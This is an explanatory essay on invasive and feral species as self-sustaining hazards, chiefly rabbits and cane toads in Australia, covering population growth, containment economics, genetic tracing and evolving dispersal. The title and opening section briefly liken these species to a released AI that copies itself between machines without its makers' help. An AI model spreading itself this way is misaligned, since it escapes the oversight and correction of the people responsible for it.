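# Invasive species and feral populations as self-sustaining hazards, and what they suggest about released AI

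## What makes a released hazard self-sustaining

An invasive species is a plant, animal or other organism that people have carried to a place it could not have reached alone, and that now breeds, spreads and does harm there. Rabbits in Australia are a well-known example, and feral pigs, which descend from farm animals, are another. These populations continue without human help because the animals breed and replace those that die, so the damage continues even though the people who released them may have died a century ago. The same description could in principle fit other released things, including an AI system able to copy itself from machine to machine without its makers' help.

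A released hazard is self-sustaining if its additions match or exceed its losses without anyone supporting it. Most hazards don't meet this definition. For example, spilled solvent evaporates, microbes digest it and rain dilutes it, and no new solvent appears.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters for a clean-up. One accident spills 1,000 kilograms of a chemical that breaks down by half each year, and another releases 1,000 animals whose number doubles each year. A crew removes half of each on the first day and does no further work.

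| Years after the clean-up | Chemical, half removed (kg) | Chemical, untouched (kg) | Animals, half removed | Animals, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 125 | 250 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 63 | 125 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 31 | 63 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 16,000 | 32,000 |

The crew's work gets the polluted site clean a year sooner and sets the animals' population growth back by a year. Five years later there are 16,000 animals, sixteen times as many as before the crew arrived. To hold the population at 500, the crew would have to remove half of it every year.

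The table simplifies real cases. Some pollutants hardly break down at all, though they don't replenish themselves when some is removed. No animal population doubles forever, because food and space run out.

### The growth multiplier

The two kinds of hazard differ in their growth multiplier, written λ (lambda), which is the factor by which a population changes in one year if nobody removes any of it. The animals in the table have λ = 2 and the chemical has λ = 0.5. A herd of 100 pigs that raises 60 young and loses 40 animals in a year ends with 120, so its λ is 1.2. At that rate, the herd doubles in a little under four years.

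A population is self-sustaining when its growth multiplier, λ, is at least 1 without outside help. A population that depends on such help can still hold steady. Suppose a herd of 100 raises 20 young a year and loses 40 animals, while a hunting club releases another 20. The count stays at 100, but the herd's own λ is only 0.8. If the club stops, about 33 animals will remain after five years.

Ecologists often express the same idea as an exponential rate, r, where λ = e^r. In *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*, Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017) compare births and immigration with deaths and emigration. The population grows when r is above zero, shrinks when it is below zero and holds steady when it is zero (λ = 1). On their account, controlling an invasive species means reducing r to zero or below and keeping it there until the population density is low enough that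 people can accept the damage.

A species' λ changes with conditions. It rises in a good season and falls with drought or crowding. It can also fall when numbers are so low that animals struggle to find mates, which is one form of Allee effect. Fleming and colleagues describe two ways for an invasion to level off. In one, the population climbs to the number its surroundings can feed and stays there. In the other, it eats down its own food supply and settles at a lower density. In both cases λ ends up hovering around 1. This isn't reassuring, because the land is full and a cull that frees up food will usually raise λ above 1 again.

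### Why the releaser stops mattering

With misuse, the harm depends on a person continuing to act. Police can arrest a poisoner, a court can take away his supplies, or someone may talk him out of it, and each of these reduces the harm still to come. But a breeding herd of released pigs feeds, mates and moves because of its own drives, so jailing, bankrupting or persuading the person who released it has no effect on next year's litters.

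Governments run into this when they try to make those responsible pay. The Australian state of Victoria's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010) includes a "risk creator pays" principle but notes that it can't always be applied. Sometimes the original import was legal, and the business responsible may be impossible to identify or may no longer exist. Fines are still useful before a release, to discourage future importers.

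Human activity still affects how an invasive species spreads after its release, even if the releaser no longer has any influence. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, note that some of the worst invaders arrived repeatedly and by several routes, that trade keeps moving organisms around, and that roads, land clearing and a changing climate help them settle and spread. They wrote the summary for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), through which governments commission reviews of research. They add that existing invasive populations will keep spreading even if no new species arrive.

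### From arrival to harm

For a long time, plant researchers and animal researchers described invasions in different terms. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pysek and colleagues, 2011) merged the competing schemes into one, and the sequence now in common use runs roughly as follows.

*Introduction* occurs when people bring a species to a place it could not have reached alone. *Establishment* occurs when the released population can replace its losses without further releases; in the terms above, its unaided λ has reached 1. *Spread* is movement outward from the first site. *Harm* is damage to native species, farms, health or property.

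A species can fail at any of these steps. The IPBES glossary entry *invasion stages* puts transport before introduction and lists the barriers a species faces: geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal and the wider environment. Rabbits reached Australia more than once before one release led to an invasion.

Harm fits the sequence less neatly than the rest. IPBES treats it as a defining feature of invasive species rather than a stage, and a single escaped animal can wreck a vegetable garden on its first night. At the scale of a country, however, damage tends to come late. Some species stay at low density for years and begin to spread only when something changes, such as the loss of a competitor. *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs* (Soto, Courtois and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a statistical model that damage costs peak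 about 46 years after a species arrives. Little damage in the first decade is therefore weak evidence that a species is harmless.

Three pigs in Australia, where pigs are not native, show how the common labels differ. The first lives in a farmer's pen. It is *alien* because people brought pigs to the country, but it is fenced in and the farmer feeds it. The second has crossed the captivity barrier by breaking through the fence. It may dig up a lot of pasture, but if it never breeds, the problem ends when it dies. The third belongs to a herd that has lived and bred in the bush for several generations. That herd is a *feral population*, meaning a wild-living, breeding population descended from domestic animals. Once it spreads and does harm, it is also *invasive*.

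"Alien" refers to geography, "feral" to ancestry, and "invasive" to what the population goes on to do. The cane toad in Australia is alien and invasive but not feral, because nobody domesticated it. Fleming and colleagues also apply "invasive" to native species, such as kangaroos, that become destructive after people alter the landscape, but Roy and colleagues keep the word for species that people introduced, which is more useful when the subject is release.

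### How many species, and at what cost

Roy and colleagues count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide, with about 200 new ones recorded each year. Researchers have documented harm from more than 3,500 of them, a little under one in ten. The share is 6 per cent for established alien plants, 11 per cent for microbes, 14 per cent for vertebrates and 22 per cent for invertebrates. The true figures are probably higher, since a species counts as invasive only after someone has studied its effects. Still, most populations that persist because they are self-sustaining have no record of doing harm.

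The minority of introduced species that are harmful do a lot of damage. Invasive species played a part in 60 per cent of recorded extinctions and were the only known driver in 16 per cent. Roy and colleagues put their worldwide cost at more than $423 billion in 2019, and think this is probably a gross underestimate. Damage made up 92 per cent of the cost and spending on management made up the other 8 per cent. The cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970, which is growth of about 15 per cent a year.

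A later attempt to improve the cost data shows how uncertain such totals are. Most published estimates come from Europe and North America, so Soto and colleagues predicted costs for countries where a species is present but nobody has published a figure. They took 162 species with reliable national cost records, modelled how much suitable habitat each has in each country, and combined this with economic output, population and farmland. AFP, in *Invasive species cost trillions in damages* (2025), reported the paper's original result of more than $2.2 trillion since 1960, or about $35 billion a year. The corrected version of the paper gives $784 billion for 1960 to 2022, or about $12 billion a year, compared with $127 billion in existing records.

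The range around that corrected figure runs from $228 billion to just over $5 trillion. Even at the low end, the existing records leave out about 44 per cent of the cost, so the finding that they fall well short is still supported, but the central number is very uncertain. It also cannot replace the $423 billion from the IPBES assessment, because it is a long-run average for 162 species, while the IPBES figure covers a single recent year for all the invasions that researchers have costed.

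### Eradication, containment and the invasion curve

Fewer options remain once a population is established. *Eradication* means removing every individual that could reproduce from a defined area and leaving no route for the species to return. *Prepare, Respond, and Recover* (Hester and Bland, 2024) includes seeds and other propagules in the definition, and requires that new arrivals be unlikely to recolonise the area. Killing 99 per cent of a population is not usefully close to eradication, because if the population doubles each year (λ = 2), the surviving 1 per cent grows back to full strength in about seven years.

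*Containment* keeps an established population inside a boundary without removing it. Full containment stops all spread beyond the boundary, and partial containment only slows it. If containment also fails, an agency can suppress the population to a tolerable density, or leave it alone and protect whatever it damages. All of these approaches are forms of *permanent management*, which means spending with no end date. According to Hester and Bland, eradication appeals to decision-makers in large part because they can expect the spending to stop.

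Hester and Bland observe that many programmes begin as attempts to eradicate an invasive species and turn into something else by default. One of their examples is the emerald ash borer, a beetle that attacks ash trees in North America. Managers first tried to eradicate it, then to contain it once it had spread too far. After it turned up outside the containment zone, they targeted the outlying populations, and they finally settled for reducing its impact with natural enemies. Its spread has cost cities, property owners, nurseries and the timber trade hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

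Agencies usually explain these choices with a diagram called the invasion curve. Time runs along the bottom and the area occupied runs up the side. The line starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off when the species has filled its potential range. The version in the Victorian framework has been influential, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *The Invasion Curve* (2023) is an adaptation of it. The original attaches a response and a rate of return to each stretch of the line:

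| State of the invasion | Response | Return on each dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Species absent, or only just arriving | Prevention | $100 |
| A few localised populations | Eradication | $25 |
| Many populations, increasing rapidly | Containment | $5–10 |
| Widespread and abundant | Protecting particular assets | $1–5 |

In the Victorian scheme, the goal shifts from prevention to eradication once a species can reproduce and spread unassisted, which is roughly when λ reaches 1.

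The order of the rows is easier to defend than the dollar figures. IPBES defines the curve by the same general pattern, with eradication becoming less likely and more expensive as a species spreads. The Victorian Government also cites an economic model of weeds in grain farming, which found the largest benefits in tackling highly invasive weeds while they were still scarce. The ratios are round numbers, and a later plan that reprints them, the *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020 2030*, marks them "indicative only". The return on prevention is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how likely the species was to arrive and how much harm it would have done, which nobody has observed at that stage. The framework notes this uncertainty and an exception to the pattern of falling returns. Australia's biological control of weeds, which uses natural enemies against plants that are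 often already widespread, has returned about $23 for every dollar since 1903.

Fleming and colleagues' more fundamental objection is to the top of the curve, where managers protect a few valuable sites and give up the rest. This suits a pest that stays put, but it works poorly for wild dogs, which range over areas far larger than any one farm, and for plants with wind-blown seed. The curve also tracks area but not density, as if damage rose in a straight line with the number of animals, which it often does not. Some pests do no visible harm below a certain density, and others do as much harm as they can well before their numbers peak. For pests that are harmless at low density, Fleming and colleagues suggest that one hard regional cull, followed by cheaper work to keep numbers low, might be better than paying to protect assets indefinitely. They add that the idea still needs investigation,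 and that persuading enough landholders to take part may be the limiting factor.

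## Why one release of rabbits spread when earlier ones did not

The First Fleet brought five domestic rabbits, the first on mainland Australia, when it founded the British colony at Sydney in 1788. Settlers imported, sold and released more over the next seven decades. Some of these rabbits lived wild close to where people released them, but none spread across the country. On Christmas Day 1859, a ship brought 24 rabbits to Victoria for Thomas Austin, a landowner who wanted something to hunt. Rabbits then spread at about 100 km a year, faster than any other introduced mammal on record, and had reached the west coast by 1906.

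All the releases were of the same species, so the one that spread must have differed from the others in the particular animals, their number, the place or the timing.

### The releases before 1859

*The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions* (Peacock and Abbott, 2013) lists nearly 300 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits between 1788 and 1900, more than 90 of them from before Austin's release. The University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* reports at least 90 importations before Austin's, which is probably too high because the records also cover sales and journeys within Australia. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) puts the share of these earlier records that describe a release into the wild at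 30 per cent or more, which would be at least 27 releases.

Most of the mainland colonies died out. Cooke and Munday, in a blog post on the history and genetics of Australian rabbits, name a few exceptions, including one at Anlaby in South Australia that dates from 1857–58. Peacock and Abbott blame the failures on native predators, especially quolls, meat-eating marsupials about the size of a cat. Quolls were abundant at the time and preyed on poultry as well as rabbits. Released rabbits thrived on many islands around Australia, nearly all of which had no ground-hunting predators.

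The earlier rabbits were also poorly suited to life in the wild. Settlers mostly shipped domestic animals, which were easier to obtain and keep on a long voyage. People at the time described them as tame, fancy-coloured or floppy-eared. Cooke and Munday add that domestic rabbits fear predators less than wild ones do and no longer burrow.

### Austin's consignment and the years after it

Austin asked his family in Baltonsborough, a village in Somerset, England, to send him wild rabbits. According to a relative, Joan Palmer, the family could find only six half-grown rabbits from nests, so they added seven grey rabbits that villagers had kept in hutches. The family sent 13 rabbits and 24 arrived after a journey of about 80 days, so the rabbits had probably bred before or during the voyage.

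The rabbits went to Barwon Park, Austin's estate near Geelong. By 1862 a newspaper reported that there were thousands. If that means at least 2,000, the population had more than quadrupled each year (λ ≈ 4.4). In 1865 Austin reported that he had killed 20,000 there. These figures come from a local paper and a proud owner rather than from counts, but even if the true number in 1862 was only 200, the population had doubled every year.

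Austin's neighbours wanted rabbits for sport too, and he gave them away freely. Cooke and Munday report large numbers up to 60 km from Barwon Park by 1867, a spread of less than 8 km a year. In 1871 there were rabbits at Donald, 270 km to the north, but pastoralists had got them from Austin and carried them there. In Sydney, the pastoralist Thomas Holt kept rabbits around his house, and a newspaper reported in 1865 that his original sixty had become several thousand despite heavy shooting.

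The law and the changing landscape favoured the rabbits. Queensland passed an act in 1863 to protect imported game, and Austin had imported his rabbits as game. Sheep and cattle farming opened up new pasture. Settlers also killed animals that might have eaten the rabbits. *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia* lists quolls and dingoes among those they marked for destruction as threats to people or farming.

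Opinion turned against rabbits as the damage grew. In Tasmania and New Zealand, where rabbit numbers began rising quickly in the 1860s, landholders came to need pest control. On the mainland, Western Australia passed a Destruction of Rabbits Act in 1883, twenty years after Queensland's game law. Rabbit Free Australia dates the spread into Western Australia to 1894, eleven years after the act. The act still came late for the country as a whole, since rabbits occupied all of Victoria and New South Wales by 1886. Some farmers abandoned their land, and neither fences nor the viruses that came later eradicated the rabbits.

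### Tracing the invasion through DNA

Historians had long blamed Austin, but the genetic evidence was unclear. *Genetic perspectives on the historical introduction of the European rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus)* (Iannella, Peacock and colleagues, 2019) compared 18 Australian populations at 7,617 points in the genome. It found three broad regional clusters and several very distinct local lineages, and concluded that rabbits had spread from several independent introductions.

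Alves and colleagues tested whether a change in the environment or the arrival of a particular kind of rabbit set off the invasion. They reasoned that a change in the environment should have made several local populations expand at about the same time, whereas if the arrival of a particular kind had set it off, rabbits across the country should descend from that one introduction.

The researchers analysed 187 rabbits: 62 from mainland Australia, two from Tasmania, five from New Zealand, 55 each from Britain and France, and eight from domestic breeds. The wild specimens dated from 1865 to 2018. The researchers sequenced each animal's exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, and compared the animals at almost two million variable sites. They then checked the results against shipping dates, newspaper reports and family recollections.

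Of the 62 mainland rabbits, 57 belonged to a single genetic group spread across thousands of kilometres. The other five came from in or near Sydney. Four of them had mostly domestic ancestry, which is consistent with descent from the rabbits of 1788 or other early domestic releases. The fifth, from Cattai National Park about 50 km from the city, closely resembled wild British rabbits, which suggests a separate importation.

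The main group shows genetic signs of having spread from Victoria. When a few animals start each new population at the edge of a spreading range, they carry only some of the available genetic diversity with them, so diversity should fall with distance from the source. Diversity was indeed highest in Victoria and New South Wales and lowest in Western Australia. Variants that were rare or absent in Britain and in domestic rabbits were also more common further from Barwon Park, as expected in theory when a rare variant happens to be present at the fast-growing edge of a range.

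Two comparisons link the group to Austin's home district. Its closest British relatives came from Hampshire, Dorset and Glamorgan, all in the south-west of Britain. The team also found that the nearer a British rabbit had lived to Baltonsborough, the more of the variants found in that rabbit but in no other British rabbit sampled also appeared in Australia. DNA inherited only from the mother suggested that the mainland rabbits in the sample descend from five imported females, with a plausible range of three to five.

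The invasive rabbits have more wild ancestry than the Sydney rabbits and less than the Cattai rabbit, as expected from a shipment of six wild and seven hutch rabbits.

This evidence for a single main origin is strong, and it accounts for most of the findings of the earlier study by Iannella and colleagues. That study had no European or domestic rabbits for comparison, and a fast expansion from one place can create regional differences. Some gaps remain. For example, records from 1870 describe a second major spread from Kapunda in South Australia, but Alves and colleagues found no distinct stock near there. Those rabbits may also have come from Austin's stock, or their descendants may never have reached the sampled sites.

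### Was it the rabbits or the country?

Alves and colleagues argue that wild ancestry allowed these rabbits to spread, by giving them either better survival instincts or more genetic variety for adapting to dry country. They did not identify a gene or trait responsible, so the cause is not settled. They also could not sample the colonies that died out, so the claim that those rabbits were domestic rests on old descriptions.

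One weakness in their case against an environmental trigger is that better conditions would have set off several invasions only if several populations were still alive and well placed to benefit. If quolls had already eaten most of the early colonies by the time settlers began to kill quolls and expand pastures, the next rabbits to arrive would have had the interior to themselves, whatever their ancestry. Austin also gave his rabbits to anyone who asked, which would have helped them spread.

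The best reply comes from Tasmania and New Zealand. Both had feral rabbits for decades without serious trouble until numbers rose sharply in the 1860s, even though their environments differ from the mainland's and from each other's. In 1869 Tasmania's surveyor general noted that the increase had coincided with a shift to the grey coat of wild English rabbits. Genetic data show wild ancestry in both places, which came to Tasmania through the mainland and to New Zealand mostly straight from Britain. But these data come from only two rabbits in Tasmania and five in New Zealand.

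Wild ancestry was not enough by itself. The Cattai rabbit had more wild ancestry than any other Australian animal in the study, yet its relatives stayed local, perhaps because Austin's rabbits had already filled the surrounding country. Holt's Sydney rabbits, which a newspaper described as the English wild breed, multiplied without starting a second continental invasion. Cooke and Munday point to the cool, wet forests of the Great Dividing Range, which would have held back rabbits moving west from Sydney. Those forests also kept Austin's rabbits from the New South Wales coast for 40 to 50 years.

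The island releases suggest that the effect of ancestry depended on predators. Even domestic rabbits could persist on islands with few ground predators, so an instinct to flee or burrow would have mattered most on the mainland. Alves and colleagues allow that environmental change may have made Australia vulnerable before Austin's rabbits arrived. A combination of ancestry, predators and environmental change fits the record better than ancestry or land use alone.

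### Propagule pressure and the Allee effect

A release can also fail because it is too small. Ecologists use the term *propagule pressure* for the number of introductions and the number of individuals in them. A larger group is less likely to die out because of a cold night or a run of male births, and repeated introductions make it more likely that one group will arrive in a good season or happen to suit the place.

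Small populations also face the *Allee effect*, in which the growth rate per individual is lower when numbers are low. Mates are harder to find, and species that feed or raise young together do worse in small groups. A weak Allee effect only slows the population's growth, but a strong one makes a population below a certain size shrink until it disappears.

The usual equation for the strong form, as *Allee Effect and Oncolytic Virotherapy* gives it for tumour cells, is:

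dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K) × (N/K − A/K)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the population changes. N is the number of animals, K is the number the surroundings can support, A is the threshold and r sets the overall speed. When N is below A, the last bracket is negative and the population shrinks. Between A and K, both brackets are positive and the population grows. Above K, the first bracket is negative and the population shrinks back towards K.

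Take a hypothetical place that can support 1,000 animals (K = 1,000), with a threshold of 100 (A = 100) and r = 5 per year. A population of 80 initially changes by 5 × 80 × 0.92 × (−0.02), a loss of about 7 animals a year. A population of 120 changes by 5 × 120 × 0.88 × 0.02, a gain of about 11 a year. Solving the equation over six years gives:

| Years after release | Starting at 80 | Starting at 120 |
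|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 120 |
| 1 | 72 | 135 |
| 2 | 61 | 165 |
| 3 | 50 | 244 |
| 4 | 38 | 537 |
| 5 | 27 | 975 |
| 6 | 19 | 1,000 |

Nobody removes any animals in either case. After ten years, the smaller population is down to about three animals, while the larger one has filled its habitat. Releasing another 30 animals at the end of the first year could have reversed the smaller population's decline by raising it from 72 to 102, just over the threshold.

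Rabbits seem to have a very low threshold, if they have one. Five females were enough to start the Australian invasion, and a Portuguese historian traced a 15th-century plague on the island of Porto Santo to a single pregnant doe. Difficulty finding mates therefore probably doesn't explain the failures before 1859. But predators could also have made small colonies more likely to fail. If the quolls around a farm take 50 rabbits a year, they will wipe out a colony of two dozen but make little difference to one of several thousand.

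### The lag phase

The flat stretch at the start of the invasion curve is the *lag phase*. *The spread of non‐native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a period of limited expansion before rapid spread.

Arithmetic alone can produce a lag. The larger population in the table gains 45 animals in its first two years and 438 in its fifth, although neither the animals nor the habitat changes. A lag can also end because the environment improves or the population adapts.

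If Alves and colleagues are right, the rabbits that spread in Australia after seventy-one quiet years were new arrivals, and the older populations never took off. Someone with only annual rabbit counts could not have told this apart from a long lag followed by sudden growth in the older populations.

### The tens rule

The *tens rule*, a popular rule of thumb, gives the odds for a species rather than for a single release. It holds that about a tenth of introduced species establish and about a tenth of those become invasive, or about one in a hundred overall. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* describes the rule's original form, which covered organisms that people had brought to Britain and made an exception for insects and other agents that people release to control weeds. About 61 per cent of these agents established, partly because people released them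 on purpose and in large numbers.

The rule greatly underestimates invasion success among vertebrates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, followed species that people had moved between the two continents and found a success rate of about 50 per cent at each step. At that rate, roughly one introduced species in four becomes invasive, 25 times as many as the rule predicts. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, extended the analysis to mammals and birds worldwide and again found much higher success than the rule predicts. These rates may be somewhat too high because failed introductions are easy to miss, but it would take a very large number of missing records to explain a difference of that size.

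Plants, on which the rule was largely based, don't follow it reliably either. In *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) tested only the second step, using a database of 9,501 established plants. In well-sampled places, between 7.2 and 33.8 per cent of established species had become invasive, averaging 17 per cent for countries and 25 per cent for continents. Islands had higher rates than mainlands.

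The estimates disagree partly because they define success differently. Jeschke and Strayer count a species as successful at the last step if it spreads, while Pfadenhauer and Bradley require negative effects. The IPBES figure for vertebrates also depends on evidence of harm, and at 14 per cent it is much closer to a tenth. A percentage is of little use unless the reader knows which step, organisms and definition it refers to.

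### Why the earlier failures were a poor guide

A colonist in 1858 judging the danger of another rabbit release might have known of 27 earlier ones, none of which had led to an invasion. If every release carried the same risk, that record would put an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the risk per release (at 95 per cent confidence), but it would not rule out any lower risk. If all 90 records had been releases, the limit would have been about 3 per cent. Even at a 3 per cent risk, two dozen more releases would be slightly more likely than not to start an invasion.

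A new release of rabbits can carry a different risk from earlier ones. The earlier releases were mostly of domestic rabbits, in a country where quolls, which are native predators, were common. Austin's included wild rabbits, and they arrived while settlers were spreading pasture, killing predators and asking for rabbits of their own. If more of the earlier releases had failed, a colonist would have been more confident without learning much about the risk of Austin's.

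Austin could have learned more by asking what rabbits had done elsewhere. On Porto Santo, rabbits had driven settlers from their homes, and the geographer Strabo had described a plague of rabbits in the Balearic Islands so severe that the inhabitants asked the Roman emperor for help. The Geelong Advertiser applied this reasoning to the hares in Austin's shipment when it arrived, urging him to keep them shut in because hares were a pest to farmers in England. The hares died of heat within a fortnight.

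## How cane toads spread, and why they sped up

Cane toads are large, poisonous toads from Central and South America. BlueSci's *Something to declare* notes that their supporters promoted them as a success in Puerto Rico, where the ecosystem is very different from Australia's. People took them to Hawaii in 1932 to eat crop pests. In 1935 Reg Mungomery, an entomologist with the Queensland government, carried about a hundred from Hawaii to Queensland, where beetles were damaging the sugar cane. By 1937 people had released toads at several places along 1,200 km of coast, so propagule pressure (the number of animals released and how often) was high from the start.

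Few people objected to the introduction, as the title of The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* suggests. But Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, criticised it in print in 1936, after the first releases.

The toads did not control the beetles. Sourbut, in an essay on Australia's introduced species, explains that the beetles live at the top of the cane, while toads are poor climbers and jumpers. Growers still had the beetles in mid-century. The first survey of the toads' effects on native animals appeared in 1975, forty years after the release. No one measured their effect on the crop until 2020, when *A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown) found that sugar production had not increased.

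### The speed of an advancing front

A population's range expands because animals breed and because they move. The standard model, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1937 and the ecologist John Skellam applied to animals in 1951, combines the two:

∂N/∂t = r × N + D × ∂²N/∂x²

N is the density of animals at distance x from the starting point, and t is time. The first term on the right represents breeding, where r is the exponential growth rate (λ = e^r). The second represents random movement, where D is the rate of dispersal in square kilometres per year. After a year, a typical animal has moved about √(2D) km along any given direction.

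Suppose that the density at the edge of the range falls away with distance as e^(−kx), so that a larger k means a steeper edge. Putting this into the equation gives a front that advances at r/k + D × k. The lowest value of that expression occurs when k = √(r/D), and a population that starts in a limited area settles at that speed:

speed = 2√(rD)

With r = 1 per year and D = 25 square km per year, the front advances 10 km a year. For the front to move five times as fast, D must be 25 times as large, or 625. Because D depends on the square of the distance moved, the toads need to move only five times as far, raising the typical displacement from 7 km a year to 35. Faster breeding alone could not produce this speed. With D still at 25, r would have to be 25, and the population would grow about 72-billion-fold in a year.

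The model predicts a constant speed as long as r and D stay the same. Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *A Toad More Traveled*, tested this against 1,911 dated records of cane toads in Australia from 1935 to 2006. The table gives the speeds they reported for the northern advance and a speed for the southern front from Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)*. The last column gives the D that each speed would need under the formula.

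| Part of the front | Speed (km a year) | D needed if r = 1 (square km a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland's east coast, early decades | 10–15 | 25–56 |
| Gulf of Carpentaria | up to 30 | up to 225 |
| Western Northern Territory, mid-2000s | up to 60 | up to 900 |
| Southern front, New South Wales | under 10 | under 25 |

Cane toads spread at about 10 km a year until around the 1960s, and more recently at 40 to 60 km a year, according to the research site Cane Toads in Oz.

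Urban and colleagues found that the toads' advance sped up on the north-western route and slowed on the southern one. The distance covered grew as time to the power 1.63 in the north-west and 0.66 in the south, where a power of 1 would mean constant speed. Better recording doesn't seem to explain the acceleration, because years with more records did not show larger gains in range.

A 1985 forecast had assumed a constant speed. Toads reached the western Northern Territory in 2006, 21 years earlier than it predicted.

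### How toads at the front move

Ben Phillips and colleagues set up 60 km east of Darwin and waited for the front of the toad invasion to reach them. Their results came out in 2006, and the Irish Times' *Toxic toads spread faster in Australia* reported that the first toads to arrive had longer legs than those that came later. Some toads covered almost 2 km in a night.

Later work complicated the role of leg length. *It is lonely at the front* found that legs had become shorter relative to body size over much of the invasion, then longer again near the front. Long legs help toads leap away from predators but may not suit months of slow travel over rough ground. In *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010) found that toads from the front had more endurance than toads from a long-colonised area but were no faster.

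The differences in how far toads travel are much clearer. Shine, Alford and colleagues pooled 44 radio-tracking studies covering 650 toads in French Guiana, Hawaii and Australia. In tropical Australia, toads moved an average of about 20 m a day in the older populations and about 200 m a day at the invasion front. Toads in French Guiana, part of the species' native range, also moved fairly little. This suggests that toads at the front started moving more, rather than toads in Queensland settling down after the front had passed.

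Most toads in the north-west also changed shelter almost every night, while many elsewhere went back to the same one. Shine, Alford and colleagues think that the toads first lost the habit of returning home and later evolved longer nightly journeys.

The speed of the front depends on how straight toads travel as well as how far. If toads moved 200 m a day and each picked a new direction at random every day, D would be only 3.65 square km a year, and with r = 1 the front would advance less than 4 km a year. A toad moving the same distance each day in a straight line would cover 73 km a year. To keep up with a front moving at 50 km a year, toads have to hold a fairly steady course, and radio-tracking shows that those at the front do.

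If toads moved 20 m a day and turned at random, the front would advance less than 0.4 km a year, far slower than even its early speeds. A few long journeys probably accounted for much of the early spread. Urban and colleagues cite preliminary data consistent with this. In those data, most moves in long-established populations are short and a few are very long, while long moves are more typical at the front. They also mention several cases of people carrying toads long distances.

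### Evidence that the differences are inherited

Toads at the front might travel further because the country there is hot and flat, or because few other toads live there. Studying a single place over time reduces the first problem. A team including the statistician Scott Sisson tracked toads for eight years as they arrived at a site in northern Australia and filled it. UNSW's *Scott Sisson collaborates on study into cane toad dispersion* (2013) reports that the earliest arrivals could move twice as far as toads already living in a region. Under the formula, doubling every toad's displacement doubles the speed of the front.

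Crowding could still explain that result, since the later toads had more neighbours. A common-garden test deals with both problems by raising the offspring of different populations under the same conditions. Phillips, Brown and Shine (2010), in *Evolutionarily accelerated invasions*, did this and found that toads with parents from the front dispersed faster than those with parents from the core of the range. *Reid's paradox revisited* reports another common-garden experiment, in which the tendency to disperse rose steadily with distance from where the invasion began.

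*The accelerating anuran* used raceways and high-speed video to test how toads hop. The study included 195 wild-caught adults and 137 captive toads, according to Cosmos' *Relentless invasion of the cane toad continues*. Toads from the invasion front hopped differently from those in the core, and the difference also appeared in toads raised in captivity.

Toads from the two areas also differ in body shape. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016), in *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, compared their heads, limbs, shoulders and hips and found differences of 0.5 to 16.5 per cent. But *It is lonely at the front* estimated that inherited differences account for only 2 to 17 per cent of the variation in limb dimensions, so leg length alone is a poor guide to how fast a toad's offspring will travel.

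### Spatial sorting

Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, argue that a moving front can produce faster animals even if being faster doesn't help them leave more offspring, as natural selection would require. They call this process *spatial sorting*. The toads that travel furthest are the only ones at the leading edge, so they breed with each other. Some of their offspring inherit, say, endurance from one parent and a habit of moving in straight lines from the other, and travel further than either. These offspring then produce the next generation at the edge.

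Their analogy is a race between rowing boats with randomly chosen crews. Each time the race stops, boats that are close together swap rowers at random. The leading boats have more good rowers, so some of the new crews at the front are better than any of the original crews.

Shine, Brown and Phillips also built a computer model in which an animal's tendency to disperse had no effect on how many offspring it left. Genes for dispersal were common at the front after 100 generations of expansion, but had not become more common after 500 generations in a stable range.

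Experiments with laboratory insects support the idea but show a smaller effect than the toads' acceleration. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* compared populations in which the insects could sort themselves by how far they moved with populations that the researchers shuffled. After ten generations, the sorted populations had spread 8.9 per cent further on average. The variance in speed among them was also 41 times as large, and the two slowest populations were both sorted. Evolution at the front therefore makes invasions faster on average and harder to forecast.

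Ordinary natural selection probably acts at the front too. Toads there have little competition, which favours those that grow and breed quickly. *The evolution of growth rates on an expanding range edge* proposed that the population's growth rate, r, would rise for this reason and found support in the Australian toads. Speed increases only with the square root of r, so a 20 per cent rise in r makes the front about 10 per cent faster.

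### How much of the acceleration is evolution?

Evolution was not enough by itself to speed up the toads' spread, since the southern front and the front moving into the dry interior slowed down. Urban and colleagues found that toads spread faster in places with high temperatures, low elevation and more roads. A model using these and a few related factors explained 73 per cent of the variation in speed.

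That percentage can't settle the question, because the environment explained almost none of the variation (0.1 per cent) independently of location. The hot north is also where toads arrived last, after decades in which they could evolve. Toads spread faster in the Northern Territory than the model predicted from the environment, which is consistent with evolution but could also be due to something the model left out.

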